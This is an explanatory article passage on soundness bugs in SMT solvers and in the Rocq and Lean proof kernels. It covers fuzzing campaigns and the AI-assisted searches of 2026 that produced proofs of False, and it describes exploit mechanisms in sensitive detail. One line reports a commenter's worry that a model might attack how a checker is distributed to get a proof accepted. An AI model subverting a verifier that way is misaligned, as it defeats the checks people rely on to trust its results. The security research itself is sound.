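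In Once4All, GPT-4 read documentation and wrote generators, but it did not read the solvers' source code to look for mistakes. The method is therefore still random search, with better inputs. Its results are weak evidence of what a strong model could find by studying the code.

### A bug in cvc5's finite-field solver

In 2026 an ordinary user of cvc5, the company TBTL, found a soundness bug that a single equation could trigger. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the bug appeared while its team was testing NAVe, a verifier for programs that use zero-knowledge proofs. Such proofs let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and some blockchains use them to protect money. The programs become equations over a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. In TBTL's example the prime has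 77 digits.

One of cvc5's methods looks for sums of the form $b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots$, which programs use to split a number into bits. If each of the $n$ unknowns is 0 or 1, the sum is at most $2^n - 1$. A sum that must equal $2^n$ or more is then impossible, and the solver can answer "unsat". The code tested the size of the sum before it had checked that the unknowns were bits. TBTL reduced the problem to this equation:

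$$2w_0 + w_1 = 4$$

cvc5 answered "unsat" because there are two unknowns and 4 is not less than $2^2$. But nothing limits $w_0$ and $w_1$ to 0 and 1, and $w_0 = 0$, $w_1 = 4$ is a solution. The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026. Until then, a verifier that relied on this method could have reported a faulty program as safe.

A fuzzer that generated random equations of this kind with small coefficients would probably have found the bug quickly, because almost any constant on the right-hand side triggers it. The difficult parts were aiming a fuzzer at this part of cvc5 and knowing the correct answers. Few other solvers handle finite fields directly, so there are few to compare with. However, a fuzzer could check answers against cvc5's older finite-field method, or choose the solution first, as STORM does.

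Finding the cause took more knowledge than triggering the bug. TBTL stress that it required algebra, familiarity with how solvers are built, and the ability to trace a wrong answer back through a chain of decisions. But the mistake was visible in the source. The size test was on line 412, and the check missing from that step was on line 420, where it protected a different step.

### Proofs that a smaller program can check

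To guard against wrong answers, solvers can supply a proof with each "unsat". Suppose the formula requires $x > 2$, $y > 2$ and $x + y < 4$. The solver may try many approaches before it finds that adding the first two inequalities gives $x + y > 4$, which contradicts the third. The proof leaves out this search and records only which inequalities to add. A separate checker adds them and confirms the contradiction. If a bug makes the solver wrongly answer "unsat", it will normally have no valid proof, and the checker will reject whatever proof it supplies.

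This is the same division of labour as between tactics and the kernel in a proof assistant. It is attractive because verifying the full code of a solver like Z3 or CVC4 is, according to Mansur and colleagues, "completely impractical". *Sundance* (2026), which presents a simple SMT solver for program verification, cites Alethe, a proposed common format for such proofs, and Logos, a checker for them that has its own correctness proof.

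To produce a proof, the solver has to justify every simplification it makes, including the shortcuts that make it fast. A shortcut without a matching proof rule leaves a gap in the proof. Arithmetic seems to be a particular problem. *LLM2SMT* (2026), which describes a solver with no human-written code, cites a 2023 paper by Haniel Barbosa on the challenges of producing and checking proofs in arithmetic.

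The search for soundness bugs also moves to the checker, and the false rewriting rule in BCF shows that even a small checker can be unsound. Proof-producing solvers are thus a good defence against most of the bugs that fuzzers found, but they don't settle how reliably search would find soundness bugs in a small checker.

### What carries over to proof kernels

Nobody seems to have published a comparable fuzzing campaign against the kernel of Rocq, Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light, so there are no bug counts to compare with the solvers' figures. We can't simply assume that kernels would give similar results, because they differ from solvers in size, purpose and the inputs they accept.

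When OpFuzz tested them, Z3 had more than 436,000 lines of code and CVC4 had more than 238,000. Rocq's kernel has about 18,000, and HOL Light's has 400 to 500. Much of a solver consists of methods for finding answers quickly, which a kernel doesn't need because it receives the finished proof. This favours kernels, but 20 of Rocq's 49 fixed critical bugs come from the parts that most resemble a solver, its fast evaluation machines and built-in numbers.

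The kernels' advantage is less clear per line of code. OpFuzz found about 0.4 soundness bugs per thousand lines in Z3 and 0.1 in CVC4, while Rocq's list amounts to nearly three per thousand lines of kernel. The comparison is rough, because the OpFuzz figures cover a year of fuzzing and Rocq's covers bugs found by any means over two decades. Still, it suggests that Rocq's kernel is safer mainly because it is smaller.

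The inputs differ even more. If a fuzzer replaces ">" with "=" in a formula, the result is still a legitimate formula that the solver has to solve. A small change to a proof usually ruins it. If a fuzzer changes the 2 to a 1 in `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, the earlier proof that "A and B" implies "B and A", the term proves "A and A" instead, and the kernel rejects it immediately. Randomly assembled terms are even less useful, because nearly all of them are ill-typed and mostly test whether the kernel can reject obvious nonsense.

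Kernels are easier to fuzz than SMT solvers in one respect, because an accepted proof of False is enough to reveal a bug and the fuzzer doesn't need a second program to supply the right answer. A fuzzer could also avoid the problem of ill-typed terms by generating simple, well-typed computations and checking whether different evaluation methods in the same kernel give the same result.

This approach would probably have found some of the bugs on Rocq's list. Random pairs of function types would very likely have exposed the native machine's faulty comparison of such types. Finding the bug in types with more than 256 constructors would have required a generator that sometimes makes very large types, which is easy to arrange, though someone could easily forget to do it. The clash between α and `__U03b1_` is much harder to find this way. A generator of random names would almost never produce that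 eight-character string, but anyone who read the line of code that builds it would know to try it.

### How much reading the source saves

A simple calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a soundness bug appears only when an input has $k$ independent features, and a random input has each of them with probability $p$. A single input then has all of them with probability $p^k$, and the expected number of trials before the first success is

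$$N_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{p^k}.$$

Now suppose that the searcher can tell when it has achieved one feature, keep it, and go on to the next. Each feature takes $1/p$ trials on average, so the total is

$$N_{\text{stepwise}} = \frac{k}{p}.$$

If a bug requires four features, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a random test, random search needs about $10^{12}$ trials to find them all together. Stepwise search, which finds them one at a time, needs about 4,000. A campaign of ten million random tests, the size of Once4All's, would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the bug.

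A well-funded attacker could plausibly run a trillion trials. At 1,000 tests a second, one machine would need about 32 years, but a thousand machines would need 12 days. With a fifth feature, the thousand machines would need 32 years, while the stepwise search would need only 1,000 more trials. Random search therefore needs roughly a thousand times more computing power for each additional feature.

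A searcher can often confirm some features separately but must get others right at the same time. The table shows the expected number of trials for the same four features when they are grouped in different ways.

| What the searcher can confirm | Expected trials |
|---|---|
| Only all four together | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| One alone, the other three together | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Two pairs | 2,000,000 |
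| Two alone, the other two together | about 1,002,000 |
| Each one alone | 4,000 |

The largest group that the searcher can't split determines nearly all of the cost.

Fuzzers do better than the top row because they start from existing formulas. OpFuzz began with the standard benchmark collection and the solvers' own test files, and Once4All with about 3,700 formulas that had triggered earlier bugs. If a starting formula already has three of the four features, finding the fourth takes only about 1,000 trials. A kernel fuzzer could likewise start from existing proof libraries, provided its changes kept the proofs well-typed. Some fuzzers also keep any input that reaches new code, which is a crude form of confirmation. OpFuzz's coverage figures suggest that this would have helped little with solvers, since most of the bugs OpFuzz found were probably in code that the existing formulas already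 reached.

Reading the source provides much better confirmation. In the cvc5 case, a reader can see that the bug requires a sum of the right form, a large enough constant, and unknowns that need not be bits. They can then modify a copy of the solver to print a message when each condition is met, and adjust the input until every message appears. Kernels like Rocq's and Lean's are open source, so an attacker can do the same with them, and the AI bug hunts of 2026 tried such directed search on both.

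Finding bugs by reading the code also takes effort, because most suspicious lines turn out to be harmless. If only one suspicion in 50 is right and each takes 4,000 trials to test, the expected total is 200,000 trials, which is still five million times fewer than the random search. The effort grows with the amount of code, so a small kernel is easier for both attackers and maintainers to read.

The source code gives little help when a mistake lies in how distant parts of the program interact and each part looks correct alone. A developer told Mansur and colleagues that one of the bugs STORM found in Yices2 came from a combination of features and an optimisation and was "not localized to a single module". A reader can still find such a bug, but has to keep much more of the program in mind and may have no intermediate step to test.

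Someone reading the code may also know what input would work but have no quick way to build it. Suppose a kernel treated two expressions as equal whenever their 64-bit fingerprints matched, without comparing the expressions themselves. The weakness would be obvious from the code, but to exploit it an attacker would need to find two different expressions with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints behave like random numbers, that takes around four billion attempts, with no sign of progress until one succeeds. With a good 256-bit fingerprint, the attack would be hopeless however well the attacker understood the code.

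Finally, the source code may correctly implement a false rule. The inconsistency that lasted 18 years in Rocq's library of sets was close to this, since the guard checker worked as intended and the inconsistency arose only in combination with an axiom. Comparing the code with its specification would not have revealed it. A searcher has to check the specification itself, for example by trying to prove each rule sound, which is how Keel's developers found the false rule in BCF.

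## Claude Opus 4.6 against the Rocq and Lean kernels in March 2026

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, to find proofs of False in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel, and in two independent checkers for Lean proofs. The checkers were nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean. The search took about 72 hours of compute on one small machine.

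| Checker | Proofs of False found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

The model also found less serious bugs, but it derived no contradiction from them. Anthropic offers Claude only as a hosted service, so the small machine cannot have run the model, and the 72 hours leave out the work done in a data centre. Even so, one person carried out the whole search.

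### What the model had to work with

Stérin had already tested the model on formal proofs. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026), posted in the Lean community's chat in February, he reported that it had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about BB(4), the largest number of steps a four-state Turing machine can take before it halts. About 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It had also worked through an 18-page university assignment and shown in Lean that a certain program never stops. He reused the set-up from these tests for the kernel search.

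This skill matters because most of an exploit is ordinary proof writing. The term has to pass every kernel check except the faulty one, so a model that could not write well-typed Rocq would never reach the fault.

Stérin also gave the model lists of past bugs and tips from experts. A list of past bugs shows which components tend to fail and how. Rocq's list is unusually informative, with 49 fixed bugs sorted by component and often explained, while Lean's list of soundness bugs is much shorter. The experts' tips were also more precise for Rocq. The results therefore show what the model achieved with different amounts of expert guidance for the two systems.

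The model could check its own results. It had succeeded if Rocq accepted a proof of False and Print Assumptions, Rocq's command for listing axioms and disabled checks, reported none.

### Two gaps in the guard checker

At least two of the seven proofs exploit the guard checker, the part of Rocq's kernel that makes sure recursive functions terminate. The first involves one recursive function defined inside another. Suppose the outer function receives the number n + 1 and passes n to the inner function. The inner function may then call the outer one on n, because n is smaller than n + 1. This is safe as long as the inner function passes n unchanged whenever it calls itself. Rocq's developers call such arguments uniform, and the kernel function `find_uniform_parameters` identifies them.

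*CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug that arose when the inner part consisted of several functions that call each other. `find_uniform_parameters` checked only the calls that a function makes to itself. If the first inner function calls only the second, and the second calls only the first, there are no such calls, so the kernel treated every argument as uniform. But an argument could grow each time one function called the other, while the kernel still treated it as smaller than the number the outer function started with. Rocq then accepted a recursion that never ends, and with it a number equal to its own successor, which is a contradiction. Print Assumptions reported nothing unusual.

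The kernel had not been checking the calls between the inner functions. Yann Leray, a Rocq developer, fixed this by changing how the kernel detects and treats uniform arguments in nested recursion. The Rocq Prover release notes list his fix under version 9.2.0, which came out on 27 March 2026, according to Rocq Prover's *All Releases*. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* traces the bug to version 8.20, from 2024.

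The second gap arises when a recursive function passes itself to another function as an argument. The receiving function could call it on anything, so the guard checker has to inspect the receiving function's body. According to VulnCheck, the checker did this when that function was a plain definition, but not when it was itself recursive. This made it possible to define a type that is definitionally equal to its own negation, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72705*, a page on a site that collects security advisories. Such a type can be used to prove False in much the same way as the forbidden type `Bad`, which contains functions from itself to False. Leray's change fixed this gap too, along with a third reported problem in the same part of the kernel.

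Random testing would have had trouble finding the first of these bugs. A generator would have to produce nested recursion, at least two inner functions, no function that calls itself, an argument that grows, and an outer call that relies on that argument. Someone reading `find_uniform_parameters` can immediately ask what happens to the calls it skips. Directed search should find this kind of bug, and a careful human reader could also have found it.

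The second bug may be decades old, or a later change to the guard checker may have introduced it. VulnCheck lists every version from 0 up to 9.2.0 as affected, but such databases also use 0 when nobody has traced a bug's origin.

### A switch that stayed off after a module closed

The best-documented fault in Rocq's module system came after Stérin's search. A module is a named group of definitions. Inside one, a user can switch off universe checking, which stops a type from containing itself. The setting is supposed to lapse when the module ends.

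Rocq stored the universe-checking setting in two places, as a general flag and as a copy inside the graph that records the order of the universe levels. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026), an entry in a database of faults in open-source software, reports that Rocq restored the flag but not the copy when the module closed. Rocq would then tell a user who asked that universe checking was on, while the kernel still accepted levels in an impossible order. With such levels, a known argument called Hurkens' paradox proves False. Print Assumptions again reported that the proof depended on no assumptions.

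The kernel had the right test but did not switch it back on, and none of Rocq's logical rules was wrong. The fix is to reset the graph's copy together with the flag. VulnCheck credits the discovery to Gaëtan Gilbert, who also found many of the earlier bugs on Rocq's list. No fix was available when OSV published the entry in August, although gares (2026) had announced the release candidate for version 9.3.0 on the Rocq forum on 24 July and expected the final release in about a month.

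Version 9.3.0 may contain the repair. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its own report of the bug on 6 October and listed its 9.3.0 packages as the fix. This is weak evidence, because Fedora closed a report of another bug in the same way even though 9.2.0 had already fixed that bug. A distribution can close such a report because it has shipped the newest version, without testing whether the bug is gone.

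### Which of the August advisories go back to March

On 24 August 2026 VulnCheck gave several Rocq bugs CVE numbers, which identify security flaws in a public catalogue that companies and Linux distributions follow. VulnCheck's credits and the original report numbers show that only some of these bugs came from Stérin's search.

Rocq's developers work on GitHub, which numbers bug reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, so a report's number shows roughly when it was filed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) links the first guard-checker bug to report 21682, and the second is report 21683. Leray's repair is number 21684 and appeared in the 27 March release.

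OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* identifies a third guard-checker bug as report 22024. The report must predate change 22081, which Leray opened on 28 May, and probably dates from late April or May. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72714* lists the module bug as number 22287, so that report came after change 22127, from 14 June.

| Fault | Credited to | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between nested recursive functions | Stérin | March 2026 | fixed in 9.2.0 |
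| Recursive function passed to another one | Stérin | March 2026 | fixed in 9.2.0 |
| Guard checker trusts an altered type parameter | Leray | April or May 2026 | fix proposed but not merged in August |
| Universe checking stays off after a module | Gilbert | after mid-June 2026 | no fix in August, possibly fixed in 9.3.0 |
| Print Assumptions misses a disabled check | Gross | already on Rocq's list | open in 9.2.0 |

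Jonathan Brossard of MOABI shares the credit for all five, presumably because he prepared the advisories. The last row is the old fault in Print Assumptions, which coqchk catches.

The bug in the third row involves the record that the kernel keeps, for every inductive type, of which parts of a value count as smaller. A function can convert its argument from one type to another that is provably equal, and OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes how this conversion can alter the record without the guard checker examining it again. A second function can then rely on the altered record to justify a recursion that never ends. The published demonstration needs two axioms, so this bug is less serious than the two from March for anyone who allows no axioms. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* nevertheless gives it the same severity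 score as the others, 6.8 out of 10, so the score doesn't help in deciding which of the five to worry about. It reflects that an attacker must get someone to check a file, and that the damage is to the correctness of results rather than to secrecy or availability.

Two of Stérin's seven proofs of False have public advisories that credit him, and Rocq's release notes confirm the repair. The other five are supported only by his report. The two confirmed bugs were adjacent in the code and a single repair fixed both, so the seven proofs may come from fewer than seven separate mistakes.

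The 2024 copy of Coq's list is out of date. The notes for version 9.1, from September 2025, add at least three inconsistencies in the guard checker. In one, the checker did not check some of a function's arguments for improper recursive calls. The other two involved nested case distinctions and a faulty simplification step. With the seven from March and the two that Leray and Gilbert found later, the total since the 2024 list is at least twelve.

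### How much seven bugs is

The model found seven proofs of False in three days. At the older rate of one critical bug a year, developers would take seven years to find that many, but at the 4.4 a year that Rocq's list averaged between 2018 and 2024, they would take about 19 months. The 2025 release notes also show that Gilbert and Leray were already finding and repairing holes in the same part of the kernel, the guard checker, before Stérin started.

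The model could not keep finding faults at that pace for a year, because a first thorough search picks up faults that have built up over a long time.

Seven bugs is fewer than the earlier estimate of about 12 to 20 latent bugs in a typical release. The result gives no reason to think that Rocq contains many bugs that ordinary use would never have revealed, although a three-day search could hardly have ruled that out.

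If VulnCheck's version ranges are correct, the bugs that Leray and Gilbert later found were already in the kernel in March, and the model missed them. It would then have found seven of the nine bugs now known to have been latent at the time, or 78%. This is an upper limit on its success rate, since others may still be hidden.

Running the same search again on the repaired kernel would give a better estimate. Suppose that each run finds a fraction $q$ of the bugs still present. If there were $N$ bugs at first, the first run finds $n_1 = qN$ and the second finds $n_2 = q(N - n_1)$. Solving for $N$ gives

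$$N = \frac{n_1^2}{n_1 - n_2}.$$

With $n_1 = 7$, the total depends strongly on the second run:

| Bugs found by a second run | Estimated total at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 |
| 3 | about 12 |
| 5 | about 25 |

The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. Searches usually find the easy ones first, so the true total would tend to be higher than the formula's estimate. Maintainers could still use the method with little effort. If a second run with the same model finds almost nothing, they have found most of the bugs that model can find, though a stronger model might find more.

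### Why the comparison with Lean is weaker

Luck alone is a poor explanation for seven finds in Rocq and none in Lean. If each of seven independent finds had been equally likely to be in either kernel, all seven would be in Rocq's once in 128 times. But the kernels have different amounts of code to attack. If Rocq's had three times as many places for a mistake, the chance would rise to about 13%, and to 18% if the seven proofs came from only six separate mistakes. Better tips for Rocq would raise it further.

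Stérin had no control group, so nobody can separate these causes. A run without tips would show how much the experts' tips contributed, and giving experts the same tips but no model would show what the model added. Running a weaker model or a fuzzer for the same number of hours would show whether Opus 4.6 was needed. To compare Rocq with Lean, one could put the same number of new, artificial bugs into each kernel and count how many the model finds. Old bugs would be less suitable because the model had descriptions of them.

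The model also dismissed as harmless some of the bugs it had noticed, and experts later turned them into exploits, which adds to the uncertainty. It was better at noticing faulty code than at using it to prove False. An attacker with some expertise could go through the bugs a model dismissed, much as Rocq's developers built exploits from Gilbert's report in 2019, so the count of seven understates what the model and a skilled person could do together.

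The dismissed bugs also affect how to read the zero for Lean. If the model fails to find a bug, the cause may be that no bug exists, that it never looked in the right place, or that it looked and drew the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone thought beforehand that Lean's kernel had a 50% chance of containing one soundness bug. If the search had a 50% chance of finding such a bug, the null result lowers the probability to one in three:

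$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If Claude had a 78% chance of finding a hole in Lean's kernel when one existed, the most that the Rocq results allow, its failure to find one would lower the probability of a hole from 50% to 18%. If the chance was only 20%, which is conceivable given the vaguer tips, the probability would fall only to 44%. The Lean result is therefore modest evidence in the kernel's favour. Four months later, Lean's developers had to fix a soundness bug in the kernel, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

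### One implementation or many features

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, read the results as a sign that Rocq's weakness is its single implementation. A Lean proof can be checked with three independently written kernels (the official one, nanoda and lean4lean), and a bug in one does no harm if another rejects the proof. Stérin's results partly fit this. No proof of False worked against the official kernel, so anyone who had also run that kernel would have been safe from the three that worked against nanoda and lean4lean.

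But the experiment attacked each checker separately, so nanoda had no chance to reject a bad proof that the official kernel accepted. Its existence therefore does not directly explain why the model found no hole in the official kernel. It may have helped indirectly, because anyone who writes a second checker has reason to study the first one closely. Carneiro's work on his own checker, for example, led him to the overflow in Lean's kernel. This kind of study would improve the official kernel, but the new checkers have bugs of their own. The model found three proofs of False in nanoda and lean4lean combined and none in the official kernel, perhaps because far more people use the official kernel.

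Another explanation is the size and feature set of Rocq's kernel. The MetaRocq Team, which studies Rocq's theory formally, describes a type checker written over more than 35 years, with guard checking, an elaborate module system, and three methods for testing whether terms are equal. Both of Stérin's bugs with advisories are in the guard checker, which Lean's kernel does not have. The bug Gilbert found requires modules in which the user can switch off a kernel check. A kernel without these features could not have had these bugs, though a second implementation of Rocq might have exposed them.

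As de Moura points out, a second checker helps little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Rocq's second checker, coqchk (now also called `rocq check`), gives limited protection against guard-checker bugs because it shares the guard checker's code. *Fix de Bruijn index bug in inductive_of_mutfix.find_ind* (JasonGross, 2026) reports that a clean-up for version 9.3 made the guard checker reject some valid functions, and that `rocq check` rejected them too. That bug affected only completeness, but a soundness bug in the same code would get past both programs just as easily.

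Writing an independent guard checker for Rocq would be difficult. Christine Paulin-Mohring implemented the first version in the 1990s, and several people have extended and repaired it since, without an exact specification of what it should accept. Even its maintainers are sometimes unsure, and in *Simpler names for guard checker*, Leray's May change, yannl35133 (2026) wrote that it "accepts cases that were rejected but not sure why". The author of a second guard checker could copy the existing code's behaviour, including any mistakes, or follow a stricter rule and reject some proofs that Rocq's users already depend on.

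## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and other Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 searched Lean's official kernel without finding a proof of False. Four months later, in July 2026, Lean's developers repaired two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. Both people who found the bugs had worked with AI models. By 21 August the developers had repaired at least six more, including three reported by an OpenAI researcher who had used the company's internal models.

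### A bug that needed access to the kernel's process

The first fix came out on 22 July in version 4.32.1. Lean (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol", an OpenAI model. The bug, issue 14484, concerned free variables, which are placeholders the kernel uses while working inside the body of a function. A finished declaration should contain none, because a placeholder has no definite meaning outside that body. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, a kind of definition whose value later proofs cannot look inside.

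An attacker needed a metaprogram to exploit this, a program that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass declarations directly to the kernel. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Lean's developers therefore concluded that the bug created no new form of attack. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for proofs that may be malicious, which has the kernel check an exported copy of the proof.

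James Hanson had reported a similar weakness in January in the Lean community's chat. A metaprogram could give the kernel a malformed natural number, and the kernel would then conclude that this number was neither at most $2^{63}-1$ nor greater. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Two rechecking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the result, so in principle someone could have used it to claim rewards on a website that pays for formal proofs. Hanson was unsure whether to call the weakness a soundness bug, since it relied on deliberately sending the kernel a malformed declaration.

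### From a famous conjecture to a short proof of False

The second July bug was more serious. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps marked as unfinished, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

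Nobody could dismiss Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture as quickly as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. Mathematicians have tested the conjecture extensively without finding a counterexample, but one could exist among the numbers they haven't tested. The result was sensational enough to attract close attention, but a false proof of an obscure lemma that exploited the same bug might have gone unexamined for much longer.

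On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. According to Leonardo de Moura's 1 August postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length, the developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

### The arguments that the kernel never checked

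The bug was in how the kernel translates nested inductive types, a process that ammkrn describes in *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*. In this harmless example, `Tree` is nested inside `Labelled`, and the translation loses part of the definition:

```
inductive Labelled (A : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : A → Labelled A n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 5 → Tree
```

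`Labelled` has two parameters, a type `A` and a number `n`, but its constructor stores only a value of type `A`. To check `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Labelled Tree 5` with an auxiliary type whose constructor takes a `Tree`. The number 5 does not occur in that auxiliary type. De Moura calls parameters like `n` phantom parameters.

Before the fix, the kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never type-checked the 5. An attacker could replace the 5 with an ill-typed expression, and the kernel would still accept the whole definition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, part of a public test suite for Lean checkers, shows that such a definition leads to a proof of False without any axioms. The fix makes the kernel type-check these arguments too.

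Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the arguments before it sends the definition to the kernel. Carneiro had described the kernel as a backup in case the elaborator fails, but here the elaborator had a check that the kernel lacked. A metaprogram could bypass the elaborator by sending the definition straight to the kernel. Lean (2026) warned that Comparator alone did not stop the exploit, because the faulty definition survived export and the official kernel again failed to check the arguments.

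The public security record, CVE-2026-72844, describes the cause differently. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the kernel also failed to check projections, the expressions that read a field from a structure. The exploit did hide a malformed projection in the unchecked argument. But if the official kernel could not recognise a malformed projection, type-checking the argument would not have stopped the exploit. So de Moura's account, in which the official kernel lacked only the check on the argument, looks more likely.

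### Why an older nanoda accepted the proof

Nanoda did check the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but it had a bug in how it checked projections. A projection records the name of a structure type, a field number and the value to read from, and a checker must confirm that the value belongs to the named type. Nanoda did not verify the name. Kumar's proof had a projection with the wrong type name in the position that the official kernel did not check, and the older nanoda accepted it.

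Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the latest version would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean offered no protection because Carneiro had ported its handling of inductive types, including the omission, from the official kernel. In June, Lean (2026) had promoted independent kernels on the grounds that disagreement between them exposes bugs. Here, the official kernel and the older version of nanoda both accepted the proof, though for unrelated reasons.

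If the model that helped Kumar had seen the report about nanoda, it needed to find only one new bug and fit the exploit to a bug already published. Otherwise, it found two bugs in separate programs and combined them. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find the nanoda bug had recently become available, so several people were likely to find it at about the same time.

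A rough calculation shows how much Breitner's explanation helps. Nanoda's repair came around 21 July, four days before Kumar published his proof. If two people independently make the same discovery at random times in a period of $T$ days, the probability that they do so within $d$ days of each other is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)^2.$$

With $d = 4$, the probability is about 2% for a period of a year, or 14% if only models from the previous eight weeks could find the bug. Breitner's explanation makes the coincidence much less surprising, though the calculation uses the dates of repair and publication in place of the dates of discovery. If the model had read the report, that would explain the timing at least as well.

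The immediate lesson for users was to keep nanoda up to date. A Hacker News commenter worried about the new practice of following nanoda's changes daily, because a model might try to get a proof accepted by attacking the way the checker is distributed. The commenter expected such attempts to be much more common than soundness bugs.

### More repairs in the following weeks

Version 4.33.0 came out on 10 August. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in this version, including the two July repairs. It classifies five as soundness fixes and one as a possible soundness fix. The other six harden the kernel or correct less serious faults. Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with three more soundness fixes.

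| Fix | What was wrong | Found by | Survives export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14498 | free variables allowed in opaque declarations | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | no |
| 14577 | phantom parameters not checked | Kumar with AI assistance | yes |
| 14609 | a fault in the module system | not named | no |
| 14613 | some universe levels not recognised as possibly the level of propositions | not named | yes |
| 14616 | users could choose names that the kernel uses internally | not named | no |
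| 14806 | answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Selsam with OpenAI models | yes |
| 14807 | some propositions treated as ordinary types | Selsam with OpenAI models | yes |
| 14838 | memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Selsam with OpenAI models | not stated |

The last column matters most to anyone who receives proofs from a stranger or an AI system. If a bug survives export, an invalid proof can get past comparator when the official kernel is the only checker.

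The three fixes without a named finder have numbers above 14577, so they date from between 28 July and 10 August. The developers probably found these bugs while reviewing the code after the Collatz case, with or without AI. Fix 14616 closed a hole much like Rocq's confusion of α with `__U03b1_`. Lean's kernel invents names containing `_nested` when it translates nested types, and a user could choose the same name for something else. The kernel now rejects such names from users.

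Fix 14613 concerns universe levels. A level expression can turn out to be 0, the level of propositions, without being written as 0. If the kernel fails to detect this, it may treat a proposition as an ordinary data type and presumably skip the restrictions that apply only to propositions.

### Three bugs that OpenAI's models found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three bugs in the table. According to Lean (2026), each needs deliberately constructed input, so none threatens a project that only processes its own code.

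The first fix, 14806, concerned the kernel's test for definitional equality. The test is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never declares unequal terms equal but sometimes fails to recognise an equality. For example, it might confirm that $a = b$ and $b = c$ but fail when comparing $a$ and $c$ directly. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in a structure that groups all terms connected by a chain of equalities. Once it had confirmed the first two equalities, it could therefore accept $a = c$ as well.

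Neither result is dangerous by itself. But the kernel ran the same check twice while generating a recursor, once for the recursor's type and once for its computation rule, and got different results. The type therefore required an induction hypothesis that the rule did not supply. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how this mismatch leads to a proof of False.

When a kernel fails to recognise an equality, it normally just rejects a valid proof, but here the failure helped it accept an invalid one. The bug was also hard to see because the equality test and the store of past results each did something reasonable on their own. Bugs of this kind are the hardest to find by reading code, but OpenAI's models helped Selsam find one. This makes it better evidence of what AI search can do than the missing check behind the Collatz proof, although nobody can calculate a success rate from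 it without knowing how much computing time and human effort the search took.

Lean (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from the bug. The kernel consulted its stored groups only when two expressions had the same fingerprint, so for each exploit the agent needed expressions with matching fingerprints. Lean's fingerprints were evidently short enough for this. Nanoda and lean-inductive-models, a new checker by Breitner, rejected both exploits. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of which pairs the kernel had compared.

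The second of Selsam's bugs, fix 14807, let users read data out of a proof. Lean must prevent this because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. A proof containing "true" would equal a proof containing "false", and reading the data from each would make true equal false. Before allowing a projection, which reads a field from a value, the kernel checked whether the value was a proof of a proposition. In some cases it couldn't simplify the type far enough to tell, and it then treated the value as if it weren't a proof instead of rejecting the expression.

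Bailey had written Nanoda separately from the official kernel, but it also accepted this proof. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug. The official kernel had a second copy of the faulty test in its code for inductive types, next to a comment that the code should call the shared version instead. The developers had to fix that copy separately.

The third bug (fix 14838) was in Lean's runtime, the code beneath the kernel that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits and overflowed with enough references, so the runtime could free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. The runtime now freezes a counter that reaches its limit. Nanoda does not use this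 runtime and was unaffected, but lean4lean is written in Lean and presumably depends on it.

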